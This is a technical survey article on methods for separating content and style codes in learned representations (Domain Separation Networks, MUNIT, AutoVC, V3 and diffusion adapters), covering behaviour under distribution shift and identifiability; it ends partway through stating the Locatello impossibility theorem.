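# Separating content from style in learned representations: methods, identifiability and behaviour under distribution shift

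## What does it mean to separate content from style?

In machine learning, separating content from style means encoding an input, such as an image or a recording, as two lists of numbers. The content code represents what stays the same across settings, and the style code represents what varies with the setting. In speech, the content would be the words and the style would be the speaker's accent. On a microscope slide, the content would be the state of the tissue and the style would be the stain that a particular hospital uses. A model with both codes could ignore the style when processing data from a new accent or hospital, or change the style to make new data. Researchers disagree about how far models achieve this separation, and they define "content" differently.

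In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the example of two collections of handwritten digits. The ink and backgrounds are white and orange in one collection and green and black in the other. The identity of the digit is the content, and the colours are the style. Each collection is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital or a drawing medium would also be a domain. Some authors call a domain an "environment".

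### One image, two codes

The usual model of such data is one short equation:

x = g(c, s)

Here x is the image, which is all that anyone observes. The letters c and s stand for latent variables, unobserved quantities that supposedly produced the data: c is the content and s is the style. The function g is the generator, the process that renders a given digit in given colours as pixels. With several domains, the style gets an index n for the domain:

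xₙ = g(c, sₙ), with c ~ p(c) and sₙ ~ pₙ(s)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". p(c) and g have no domain index because content has the same distribution, and rendering works the same way, in every domain. All the difference between the collections therefore comes from the distribution of colours. Timilsina and colleagues also assume that g is smooth and invertible, so that each image comes from exactly one pair of c and s.

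An image of a green 7 on black, at 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, consists of 2,352 numbers. An encoder is a network that turns those numbers into codes. An ideal content code could have ten entries, with a 1 in the place for seven and zeros elsewhere. An ideal style code could have six entries, for the red, green and blue levels of the ink, (0, 1, 0), and of the background, (0, 0, 0). A white 7 on orange would then share only its content code with this image, and a green 3 on black would share only its style code. A decoder, the network that turns codes back into an input, could combine the content code of the green 7 with the style code of any white-on-orange digit to draw a white 7 on orange.

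These numbers are one possible content code. A code with its ten entries scrambled would work equally well, as long as we could still read the digit from it but not the colours.

### Single factors and blocks

A representation is disentangled if separate parts of it respond to separate latent variables, or to separate groups of them. These are two quite different goals, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field had no single accepted definition.

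The more ambitious aim is for each entry of the code to represent a single factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained a network with ten code entries on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. Five entries carried information, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation. None represented shape, which most people would call the content. Higgins and colleagues had left discrete factors to later work.

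Separating content from style usually means the more modest aim of separating two blocks of variables. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) defined this exactly in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. A learned code ĉ recovers the content block c if ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. The code then contains all the information about c and nothing else, but h may mix the variables within the block in any invertible way.

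Separating content and style as blocks is a weaker requirement than separating every factor. Suppose the style of a digit image consists of the brightness of the ink, a, and the brightness of the background, b. A style code with the entries a + b and a − b is a perfect block code, since both brightnesses can be recovered from it. It fails as a factor-by-factor code, because changing the ink alone changes both entries. A code with a separate entry for every factor can be sorted into content and style blocks, but knowing the blocks is not enough to unmix the factors inside them. For many purposes this mixing doesn't matter. For example, a classifier that predicts the digit from the content code can undo the mixing itself.

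The block version also allows style to depend on content, as in the work of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Work on single factors typically assumes that the factors are independent, but real factors often are not. For example, the way light falls on an object depends on the object's shape. The block version still needs additional information or assumptions, because unlabelled images alone are not enough to identify the right split, as Locatello and colleagues proved for independent factors.

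### Content is whatever stays fixed

A digit's identity counts as content here only because it stays the same while the colours change. If the two collections had shared their colours and differed in their digits, the model would have encoded colour in c.

Whether handwriting counts as content or style depends on the data. Two green sevens on black still differ in slant and thickness, and because the generator has no inputs besides c and s, the handwriting has to go into one of them. Timilsina and colleagues list only the two colours as style in the caption to their digit picture, but add writing style in the text. If the data come in pairs that each show one drawing in two colour schemes, slant never changes within a pair, so it counts as content. If each pair instead shows sevens by two different people, slant changes and counts as style. With unpaired collections, the test is whether a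 feature has the same distribution in each collection. If the same people wrote both collections, slant passes this test and counts as content, even though it varies from one image to the next. Researchers often make pairs by altering images artificially, and their choice of alteration then determines what counts as content.

The same factor can be treated as content or as style. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, fitted one set of face photographs twice, once with head pose as the style and once with the person's identity as the style, and both versions worked. Content often coincides with what a classifier needs, but it doesn't have to. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses the example of facial expressions, where identity is irrelevant to recognising the expression, though it may well dominate the pixels.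 If the task is to recognise the person, identity is what the classifier has to predict.

The division into domains therefore carries information that a careless data collector can destroy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. After the shuffling, one can no longer tell which properties stay the same from writer to writer.

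### From bilinear models to deep networks

The vocabulary goes back to the 1990s. Freeman and Tenenbaum (1996), in *Learning bilinear models for two-factor problems in vision*, wanted to "disentangle" pairs such as font and letter, or face identity and head pose, and called the members of each pair style and content. Their full account of 2000 models an observation y as

y = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ

where the numbers aᵢ describe the style, the numbers bⱼ describe the content, and each wᵢⱼ is a fixed basis image. The model is called bilinear because, with the style held constant, y is linear in the content, and the reverse. Multiplying a by b lets the style change how the content appears. A model that only added a style image to a content image could not do that.

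Tenenbaum and Freeman wanted to classify known content in a new style, extend a new style to content not yet seen in it, and translate new content from a new style into a familiar one. They tested classification on recordings of eleven English vowels, with eight speakers for training and seven others for testing. Guessing gives about 9%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, scored 56%, and the best result they knew of without any adaptation to the speaker was 61.7%. Their method gave each speaker a style matrix. For a new speaker, it alternated between estimating the matrix from provisional vowel labels and relabelling the vowels with that matrix. It scored 75.8% with the test recordings grouped by speaker, and 69.8% without the grouping. When they held out each of the fifteen speakers in turn, nearest neighbour did better than their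 method on one.

Bilinear models needed training data labelled for both style and content, and they could only combine the two by multiplication and addition. Deep networks could combine them in more complex ways, and researchers hoped they would also remove the need for labels. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made disentangling a general goal for the field and distinguished it from the older goal of invariance. Invariant features discard a nuisance factor such as colour, while disentangled features keep it but represent it separately from the other factors. They argued for keeping it because one seldom knows in advance which variations a later task will need, and the same features may serve several tasks. They concluded that the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

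### What the separation is supposed to buy

The first hope is that separating the factors will help with transfer. If many tasks depend on overlapping sets of factors, a representation that separates them should be useful across those tasks. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that representation-learning algorithms won two transfer-learning contests in 2011. Those wins support learned representations in general but provide little evidence about disentangled ones.

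Robustness is the most important benefit when the domain changes. For example, a digit classifier that uses only the content code should not be affected by the ink. Controlled generation is perhaps the easiest benefit to picture, since it means changing the style code and decoding. It can also help with robustness, since a generator that changes one attribute and leaves the others alone can supply training images missing from the original data, as Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*.

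The remaining promised benefit is that new tasks would need fewer labels. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that a learner with disentangled features could quickly find the few that are relevant to a new task. In an early large test, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no sign that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. Those models were trained to separate individual factors without labels or paired examples, so the result leaves open whether using such guidance to separate only two blocks, content and style, would reduce the number of labels needed.

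### The networks involved

Most methods build on a few kinds of network. One is the autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together with the error in reconstructing the input as the loss. The encoder's output, called the code, usually has far fewer numbers than the input, so it has to summarise it. For an image of a handwritten digit, the loss does not require the code to separate which digit it is from how it is drawn.

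A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single point, and decodes a random sample from it. Its loss includes a penalty for distributions that differ from a fixed reference, usually a standard Gaussian, whose entries are independent. The network that Higgins and colleagues trained on hearts, ovals and squares was a variational autoencoder with this penalty multiplied by four to push the code's entries towards independence.

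Adversarial training gives two networks opposed objectives. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce images that pass as real, while the other learns to tell them from real ones. The same method can remove domain information from a content code. A second network learns to predict the domain from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail.

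### Four shifts

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For the digits, a table with a row for each digit d and a column for each colour k can record the share of images with each combination, p(d, k). Wiles and colleagues assume that only this table changes between training and use, while the way a given digit and colour turn into pixels stays the same. Sun (2022) writes in *Beyond Invariance* that the table can change through the correlation between the label (digit) and the nuisance (colour), or through the totals for either one.

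| Shift | Digit example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New colours | Purple digits appear only in use | p(k) is zero in training and positive in use |
| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | Sevens go from a tenth of the images to half | p(d) changes; the colours of each digit do not |
| Changed correlation between digit and colour | Sevens are mostly green in training, mostly orange in use | p(k given d) changes |
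| Held-out combinations | Training has sevens and green digits, but no green sevens | p(d, k) is zero in training and positive in use, though p(d) and p(k) are positive in both |

To test a model on new colours, Wiles and colleagues require at least two colours in training, because a model that has seen only one cannot learn that colour varies independently of the digit. An encoder that perfectly separates digit from colour in green and orange images may still behave unexpectedly on purple ones, which it has never processed. In a milder version of this shift, the training set includes a few purple digits.

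A change in class frequencies alters the distribution of the content itself. If one post office handles far more sevens than another, digit identity no longer meets the definition of content as whatever has the same distribution in every domain, though we would still want to call it content.

In the most famous demonstration of a changed correlation, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network to say whether an MNIST digit was below five. They flipped the label on a quarter of the images, so a network that read every digit perfectly would score only 75%. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. A network trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the pooled data, scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, far below chance. The same kind of network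 trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test. The set-up is deliberately harsh, because colour predicted the label better than the digit did during training, and a rule based on colour alone would have averaged 85% there.

Leaving combinations of factors out of training is the extreme case of a correlation between them. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example where every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. Shape and colour then carry identical information, so no amount of such data would show whether the labels refer to shape or colour. There is more hope of telling the factors apart when only some combinations are missing, so that each digit, for example, still appears in several colours. Higgins and colleagues tested a version of this with their shapes by leaving certain combinations of factors out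 of training.

Real datasets rarely contain only one type of distribution shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted twelve datasets by type of shift. In Waterbirds, a collection of images of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, the background is misleadingly correlated with the type of bird, and some backgrounds and classes are more common than others. The rarest combination of bird and background makes up 56 of the 4,795 training images.

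## How do models split an input into two codes and recombine them?

An autoencoder with two codes can reach the same low reconstruction error whether it puts the digit in one code and the ink in the other, or puts everything in the first and leaves the second empty. To get a useful split, researchers have to add something, such as an extra loss, a very narrow code, or a label for the domain each image came from. Each addition is an assumption about how content and style differ, and that assumption determines the split. If it is wrong for the data, the split will be wrong too, even when the loss is low.

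### Domain Separation Networks

In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) wanted to train a classifier on labelled images from a source domain and use it on a target domain for which they had only unlabelled images. In one experiment, the source was SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, and the target was the handwritten digits of MNIST. They assumed that the two domains contain the same classes and differ mainly in low-level properties such as noise, lighting and colour.

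Their model has one shared encoder for both domains, E_c, and a private encoder for each domain, E_p. Every image x therefore gets two codes, a content code h_c = E_c(x) and a style code h_p = E_p(x). A single decoder D receives the sum of the two codes, while the classifier G receives only the content code:

x̂ = D(h_c + h_p), ŷ = G(h_c)

Training minimises four losses at once, with weights α, β and γ:

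L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity

The task loss is −Σ y · log ŷ, summed over the source images, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each image, this is minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. This loss trains the content code to include the digit but doesn't keep the lighting out of it.

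The reconstruction loss applies to both domains. For an image with k pixels it is

(1/k) ‖x − x̂‖² − (1/k²) (Σ (x − x̂))²

The first term is the ordinary mean squared error, and the second subtracts the part of the error that all pixels share. If the reconstruction is too bright by the same amount d everywhere, both terms equal d² and cancel, so the model can learn shapes without having to match overall brightness. Reconstruction also trains the private encoders, because any detail missing from the content code has to reach the decoder through the style code.

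The difference loss discourages the two codes from overlapping. Let C be a matrix whose rows are the content codes of the images in one domain, and P the matrix of their style codes. The loss for that domain is

L_difference = ‖Cᵀ P‖²

and the total adds up both domains. To compute an entry of CᵀP, one takes one entry of the content code and one entry of the style code, multiplies them for each image, and adds the products over all images. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all these entries. The loss is zero when every content entry is orthogonal to every style entry.

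The similarity loss pushes the content codes of the two domains towards the same distribution. One of the two versions Bousmalis and colleagues tried, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function κ(a, b) that is large when the codes a and b are close. The loss is the average κ within the source plus the average κ within the target, minus twice the average κ between them. If both sets of codes come from the same distribution, these terms cancel out.

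### Gradient reversal

The other version is adversarial training against a domain classifier. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ_d to lower its loss, L_domain, and the encoder's parameters θ_c to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks makes both updates possible in the same training step. It leaves the code unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, which computes how each parameter affects the loss, it flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder.

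Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Adaptation with Domain Separation Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, wrote out the resulting updates. With step size μ, and leaving out the reconstruction and difference terms, they are

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

θ_c ← θ_c − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_c − γ ∂L_domain/∂θ_c)

The minus sign in front of γ reverses the gradient that the encoder receives from the domain classifier. Suppose one entry of the content code tends to be higher for house numbers because the photographs are blurry. The domain classifier puts more weight on that entry. An ordinary gradient would make the encoder widen the gap between the domains, which would help the classifier, but the reversed gradient makes the encoder narrow it. Ideally this continues until the entry has the same distribution in both domains and the classifier can only guess, although a stronger classifier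 might still detect some trace of the domain.

The task loss trains the model to keep features that predict the digit. If one of those features also predicts the domain, the alignment loss trains the model to remove it. This conflict is one way that aligning domains can raise the error.

### How much the split helped

Bousmalis and colleagues tested the model on four pairs of domains. The table shows accuracies on the target domain, in per cent. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into photographs.

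| Training | MNIST to MNIST-M | Synthetic digits to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST | Synthetic to real traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 56.6 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Mean discrepancy alone | 76.9 | 88.0 | 71.1 | 91.1 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 77.4 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 92.9 |
| Split, with mean discrepancy | 80.5 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 92.6 |
| Split, with gradient reversal | 83.2 | 91.2 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
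| Trained on labelled target | 98.7 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

From SVHN to MNIST, accuracy rose from 59.2% without adaptation to 70.7% with adversarial alignment by gradient reversal, and to 82.7% when the split was added. A network trained on MNIST reached 99.5%, nearly 17 points higher. The split's 12-point gain over gradient reversal alone was the largest of the four dataset pairs, and the other three gained between 0.2 and 5.8 points. When the similarity loss was the mean discrepancy instead, the split added only 1.1 points on SVHN to MNIST.

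For each digit task, Bousmalis and colleagues also used 1,000 labelled target images to choose settings such as the loss weights. They had tried a procedure that needs no target labels, but its scores did not always agree with the test accuracy. They treated every method the same way, so the comparison between methods is fair. Someone with no target labels would have to choose the settings another way and might get worse results.

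In a test on photographs of small objects, the benefit of adaptation depended heavily on the task. The model learned from computer renderings and had to name each object and estimate its orientation. It named 100% of the objects correctly, up from 47.3% without adaptation. But its average orientation error was still 53 degrees, compared with 6.5 degrees for a network trained on the real photographs.

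In speech recognition, Meng and colleagues used clean recordings as the source domain and recordings from buses, cafés and streets as the target. Their decoder received the two codes concatenated instead of summed. Splitting the input into two codes led to 11.08% fewer word errors than gradient reversal alone.

### Orthogonal codes can still share information

When Bousmalis and colleagues removed the difference loss, accuracy on transfer from SVHN to MNIST fell from 82.8% to 80.5%. That is still about ten points higher than with gradient reversal alone, so most of the gain on this task seems to have come from the private encoders and the reconstruction.

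The difference loss also does less than its name suggests. Take three images, a content code with a single entry c, and a style code that is simply the square of c:

| Image | Content c | Style c² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to zero, so the difference loss is at its minimum, zero. Yet the content code completely determines the style code. A style of 0 also determines the content, and a style of 1 rules out one of the three content values. If the three images are equally common, the style code carries 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in the content code. Subtracting the averages first would not help, because the average of c is already zero, so the two codes are uncorrelated as well as orthogonal. The loss measures only linear relations, and neural networks can easily produce and use other kinds.

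The loss can also penalise independent codes. Suppose c and p each take the values 1 and 3, and all four pairings are equally common. Neither code gives any information about the other, but the products are 1, 3, 3 and 9, which sum to 16, so the loss is 16² = 256. Halving every number in both codes also cuts the loss to a sixteenth without removing any information.

Ideally, one would minimise the mutual information between the codes, which is the number of bits each gives about the other. Gholami, Sahu and colleagues considered this in *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) but judged it intractable to compute. They dropped orthogonality and instead trained the private code to carry as much information as possible about the domain label, and the shared code as little as possible. This addresses style in the content code but not content in the style code, since a private code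 that copied the entire image would still satisfy their objective.

Domain Separation Networks separate content from style mainly through the similarity loss, which is based on the assumption that content has the same distribution in both domains. The task loss selects the part of the content that predicts the label, and the style code holds the remaining information the decoder needs to reconstruct the input.

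### MUNIT: swapping the style code

The classifier in Domain Separation Networks uses only the content code, so the decoder is needed only during training. Image translation also needs the decoder after training, to generate the output image. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUNIT, a model that can turn outline drawings of shoes into photographs and is trained without matched pairs of drawings and photographs. One outline could belong to a black shoe or a red one, but earlier models for unpaired data produced almost the same picture every time.

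MUNIT assumes the usual model of content and style but gives each domain its own decoder, so x₁ = G₁(c, s₁) and x₂ = G₂(c, s₂). Huang and colleagues define content as the spatial structure of a picture and style as how the picture renders that structure.

They built this definition into the networks. The content encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid, so its code still records what is where. The style encoder ends by averaging over all positions, which leaves a short list of numbers with little room for layout. The decoder starts from the content grid and applies the style through adaptive instance normalisation:

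AdaIN(z, γ, β) = γ (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + β

Here z is one channel of the grid (the values of one feature at every position), and μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of those values. A small network computes the new scale γ (unrelated to the loss weight above) and the new offset β from the style code. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 3, 3 at four positions. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalising gives −1, −1, 1, 1. If γ = 5 and β = 10, the result is 5, 5, 15, 15. A channel with the values 10, 10, 30, 30 would give the same result. The output keeps the pattern across positions, but the style code alone sets its overall level and contrast.

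The content encoder also normalises its channels, which removes their original means and contrasts. Those statistics carry much of the style, so the style encoder does not normalise its channels.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Encode an image x₁ into its content code c₁ and style code s₁, decode them, and penalise any difference from x₁.
2. Draw a random style s₂ for the other domain from a standard Gaussian and decode the translation G₂(c₁, s₂).
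3. Encode the translation again, and penalise any difference between the recovered codes and the c₁ and s₂ that went in.
4. Train a discriminator to tell translations from real images of the second domain, and train the rest of the model to fool it.

The same steps run in the other direction. Recovering c₁ encourages the translation to keep the content, and recovering s₂ stops the decoder from ignoring the style.

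Huang and colleagues removed these penalties one at a time and asked people to compare the resulting shoes with those from the full model, MUNIT, where 50% would mean equal quality. People preferred the reduced model 6.0% of the time without image reconstruction, 20.7% without content recovery and 28.6% without style recovery. Removing style recovery also reduced the variety of shoes per outline, measured as the average perceptual distance between two outputs, from 0.109 to 0.070. A high variety score does not necessarily mean better images, since the model without image reconstruction had the highest score, 0.213, and the worst images. An earlier method that trained on pairs did slightly better than MUNIT on quality, at 56.7%, and about equally well on variety.

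To translate an outline, a user can sample the style code at random or take it from a reference picture, such as a photograph of a red shoe. When MUNIT translated between cats and dogs, it mostly kept the pose but changed the animal's shape a good deal, so content in that model was closer to pose than to anatomy.

The separation here depends on two assumptions. The first is that both domains have the same distribution of content. Huang and colleagues proved that the content codes of the two domains have the same distribution if training reaches its optimum, but this result applies to whole collections of images, not to any single image. The second assumption, which is built into the architecture, is that a model can apply style evenly across an image.

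In *Unsupervised Multi-Domain Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation with Explicit Domain-Constrained Disentanglement*, Xia, Yang and Xue (2019) trained a model similar to MUNIT to sharpen blurred photographs of faces, with blur as the style. The sharpened faces had different contours from the originals, which suggests that the style code had captured part of the face's shape. To address this, they first trained a style extractor on single domains by swapping the style codes of two images from the same domain and requiring both images to stay the same. This training limits the style code to what a whole domain has in common and pulls individual images towards an average style.

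### A narrow code for speech

*AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) converts a recording of one person into the voice of another. The content is roughly the words and intonation, and the style is the speaker's voice. The system uses neither a discriminator nor a domain classifier.

The style code comes from a separate network, pretrained on 3,549 speakers to give similar codes to recordings of the same person and different codes to recordings of different people. With this network fixed, a content encoder and a decoder are trained mainly to reconstruct each recording from its content code and its speaker's style code. A smaller penalty keeps the content code of the reconstruction close to that of the original. The model never converts one voice to another during training, but it can do so afterwards if given another person's style code.

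This works because the content code is smaller than the recording. If it were as large, the encoder could copy everything into it, including the voice, and the decoder could ignore the style code. A smaller code forces the encoder to leave something out. Leaving out words raises the error, but leaving out the voice doesn't, because the decoder already gets the voice from the style code. If the code is too small, the encoder leaves out some of the words too.

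AutoVC represents sound as 80 numbers per frame, at 62.5 frames per second. Its content code represents every 32 frames, about half a second, with 64 numbers instead of 2,560. Qian and colleagues compared this code with a narrower one and a wider one. For each width, they trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers a code came from.

| Content code | Compression | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified |
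|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 320 to 1 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Chosen | 40 to 1 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 1.25 to 1 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The chosen width is a good compromise, though 12.0% is still well above the 2.5% that guessing would give. On a set of 20 speakers, the figure was 14.2%. An earlier voice conversion system, which used adversarial training to remove speaker information, reported 45.1% in a similar test.

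Qian and colleagues also proved a theorem about this design. Its main conditions are that each speaker has a single style code that no other speaker shares, that speech from every speaker contains the same amount of information, and that the content code is just large enough for what remains once the speaker is known. Under these conditions, as recordings get longer, there is an encoder and a decoder whose loss goes to zero and whose conversions have the same distribution as real speech by the target speaker. The theorem does not establish whether training will find this pair, or how wide to make the content code for a given set of recordings.

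The separation depends on a well-chosen width for the content code and on the assumption that the style can be supplied from outside. Anything missing from the speaker code is treated as content. For example, if the speaker network does not capture room echo, the content code has to carry it, and the converted voice will have the same echo.

### Variation within and between samples

*Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents V3, a method that uses neither domain labels nor a pretrained style code. V3 needs samples made up of several fragments, such as the digits of a phone number written in one ink. The digits change within a phone number while the ink stays the same. The ink changes between phone numbers, but the same ten digits recur.

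The encoder computes a content code and a style code for each fragment. The model then replaces the content code with the nearest of K entries in a learned codebook, so with K = 10 the content can take only ten values. The decoder reconstructs the fragment from the codebook entry and the style code.

To compare how much the codes vary, Wu and colleagues use the average distance between all pairs in a set. They compute it among the fragments of a sample, and among the averages of different samples. The codes should show this pattern:

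| | Between fragments of one sample | Between averages of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Large | Small |
| Style | Small | Large |

Each row and each column contains a large value and a small one, which gives four comparisons. Each comparison adds the loss

max(0, 1 − large / (r × small))

where r is a threshold above 1. With r = 5, a large value only twice the small one costs 0.6, and once it is five times the small one the cost is zero. The cut-off matters because the aim is a clear difference between the codes, and there is no need to keep increasing it.

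On artificial phone numbers in eight inks, the ten codebook entries matched the ten digits with 89.2% accuracy, although the model was trained without labels. With twenty entries, the accuracy was 99.7%. Accuracy was much lower on real data, at 47.6% on house numbers from SVHN with twenty entries and 24.7% on the sounds of English speech with eighty. On speech, the style code also kept much of the content. The two other unsupervised methods in the comparison did worse, reaching at most 26.0% on house numbers and 10.8% on speech.

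Wu and colleagues also tested both models on phone numbers in new ink colours. V3 at first recognised only 57.8% of the digits, while the model trained with digit labels recognised 84.2%. After further training on one unlabelled example of each digit in each new colour, V3 reached 91.3%, and with ten examples of each it reached 99.0%. The label-trained model reached 92.7% after further training on ten unlabelled examples of each.

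V3 assumes that content changes quickly within a sample and draws on the same vocabulary across samples, while style changes slowly. A long phone number fits this well. Many house numbers have only two or three digits, so their averages differ a lot by chance, which may partly explain why SVHN was hard. The losses don't define content as digits, so if every sample repeated a single digit in many colours, the codebook would fill up with colours. Contrastive learning on altered copies of an image uses groups in the opposite way, treating whatever the copies share as content.

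V3 also needs someone to divide the data into fragments beforehand, and it cannot handle overlapping content such as several notes played at once.

### Separate adapters in diffusion models

Much recent work on images starts from a large diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Such a model has already learned what "dog" and "watercolour painting" look like. Researchers can then train two small sets of changes to the model's weights, called adapters, one for a picture's content and one for its style. These adapters replace the two codes that an encoder would otherwise be trained to compute.

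The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, W = W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 64, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of a million.

*UnZipLoRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) trains a subject adapter and a style adapter on a single picture, such as a microscope drawn in an unusual style. In the simplest approach, the model would have both adapters attached and learn to reproduce the picture from a prompt describing both subject and style. Either adapter could then learn the whole picture, because both would process the whole prompt. UnZipLoRA uses three measures against this.

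The first measure applies in the layers where the text influences the image. The original weights receive the full prompt x, the content adapter ΔW_c receives only the phrase for the subject, x_c, and the style adapter ΔW_s receives only the phrase for the style, x_s. The layer adds up the results:

W₀ᵀ x + ΔW_cᵀ x_c + ΔW_sᵀ x_s

Next, each adapter may change only its most important columns in each matrix, up to 30% of the total, and a loss penalises columns that both adapters use. Finally, some blocks of the network are mainly for content and others mainly for style. An earlier method, B-LoRA, had found blocks in the same diffusion model, SDXL, that mostly affected one or the other.

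After about 600 training steps, a user can load the content adapter alone to show the microscope in an ordinary style, load the style adapter alone to draw something else in the original style, or add the two together. The two adapters can also come from different pictures.

Liu and colleagues asked 34 people to compare the results. They preferred UnZipLoRA's separation to B-LoRA's 62.7% of the time, and to the separation from adapters trained separately with a standard method 91.2% of the time. Comparisons between stages of the method reveal more about how it works. With the prompts separated, 91.7% preferred the subject to the baseline's, but only 12.4% preferred the style. Separating the columns made style somewhat worse still. Only the separation by blocks clearly improved style, with 86.4% preferring it to the previous stage's.

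The penalty on shared columns has the same weakness as the difference loss in Domain Separation Networks. Two adapters can change entirely different columns and still both learn the colour of the microscope. Where the colour goes depends largely on the wording of the prompt and what the diffusion model already associates with those words. Liu and colleagues criticise B-LoRA for treating the colour of a balloon as style, but nobody can tell from a single picture of a red balloon whether the red belongs to the balloon or to the painting. UnZipLoRA also works poorly on very abstract styles that distort shapes. In one example, a bear kept its unnatural shape after the style should have been removed.

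Separation by blocks assumes instead that a pretrained network already handles content and style in different places. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Flux, a newer diffusion model with 57 blocks. They generated images from one prompt while giving some of the blocks a second prompt, and checked which prompt the image followed. When blocks 20 to 29 received a prompt with a different object, the object changed in every image, but a different colour in the prompt had no effect. Blocks 30 to 57 showed the reverse, with the colour changing in 95% of the images. The result is clean, but the only style tested was colour, so it does not show that brushwork or texture follows the same division.

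Training adapters also made the division less clean. With content adapters in blocks 20 to 29 only, subjects lost some of their identity. Adding blocks 30 and 31 restored the identity but also brought in some of the style. SplitFlux therefore halves the rank of the adapters in those two blocks, which limits how much information they can hold, and doubles the size of their effect.

SplitFlux scored 0.808 on a measure of how well the content matched the original picture, compared with 0.756 for ordinary adapters on Flux and 0.567 for UnZipLoRA on the older SDXL. Ordinary adapters on the newer model therefore already achieve most of the improvement over UnZipLoRA. The comparison also put UnZipLoRA at a disadvantage. It normally gets a short description of the subject and style, but the SplitFlux team gave it generic wording because they considered it impractical to write separate descriptions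 for every image.

*CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) again assigns content and style to separate layers, with content in the lower and middle layers and style in the higher ones. Markers in the prompt control which adapters are active, and users can adjust each adapter's strength.

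## Why can unlabelled data alone not fix the split?

The methods above all add something to the reconstruction loss. Assuming only that content and style are independent would be simpler, but it isn't enough to separate them. Many different pairs of independent codes explain the same images equally well, so a model trained to find one such pair may not find content and style.

### Two Gaussian variables

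Suppose that images of a digit differ only in slant, z₁, and in the brightness of the ink, z₂. The two are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution. Slant is the content and brightness is the style. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of the old variables is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The new variables describe the same points using axes at 45 degrees to the old ones, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². The new variables therefore have the same joint density as the old ones, so they are also independent standard normal variables.

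If a generator g(z₁, z₂) draws the images, another generator can draw the same images, with the same probabilities, from the new variables:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2)

Yet each new variable mixes slant with brightness. If brightness rises by 1 and slant stays the same, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. If a model used u₁ as its content code, the code would change with brightness, and nobody could work out the slant from u₁ alone. The split fails even by the looser standard of separating two blocks. More images would not reveal the mistake, because both generators produce the same distribution of images.

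### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem is not special to Gaussian variables. Their theorem concerns a latent vector z with d > 1 independent entries, so that its density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). For any such density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible values of z to itself, with these two properties:

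∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u

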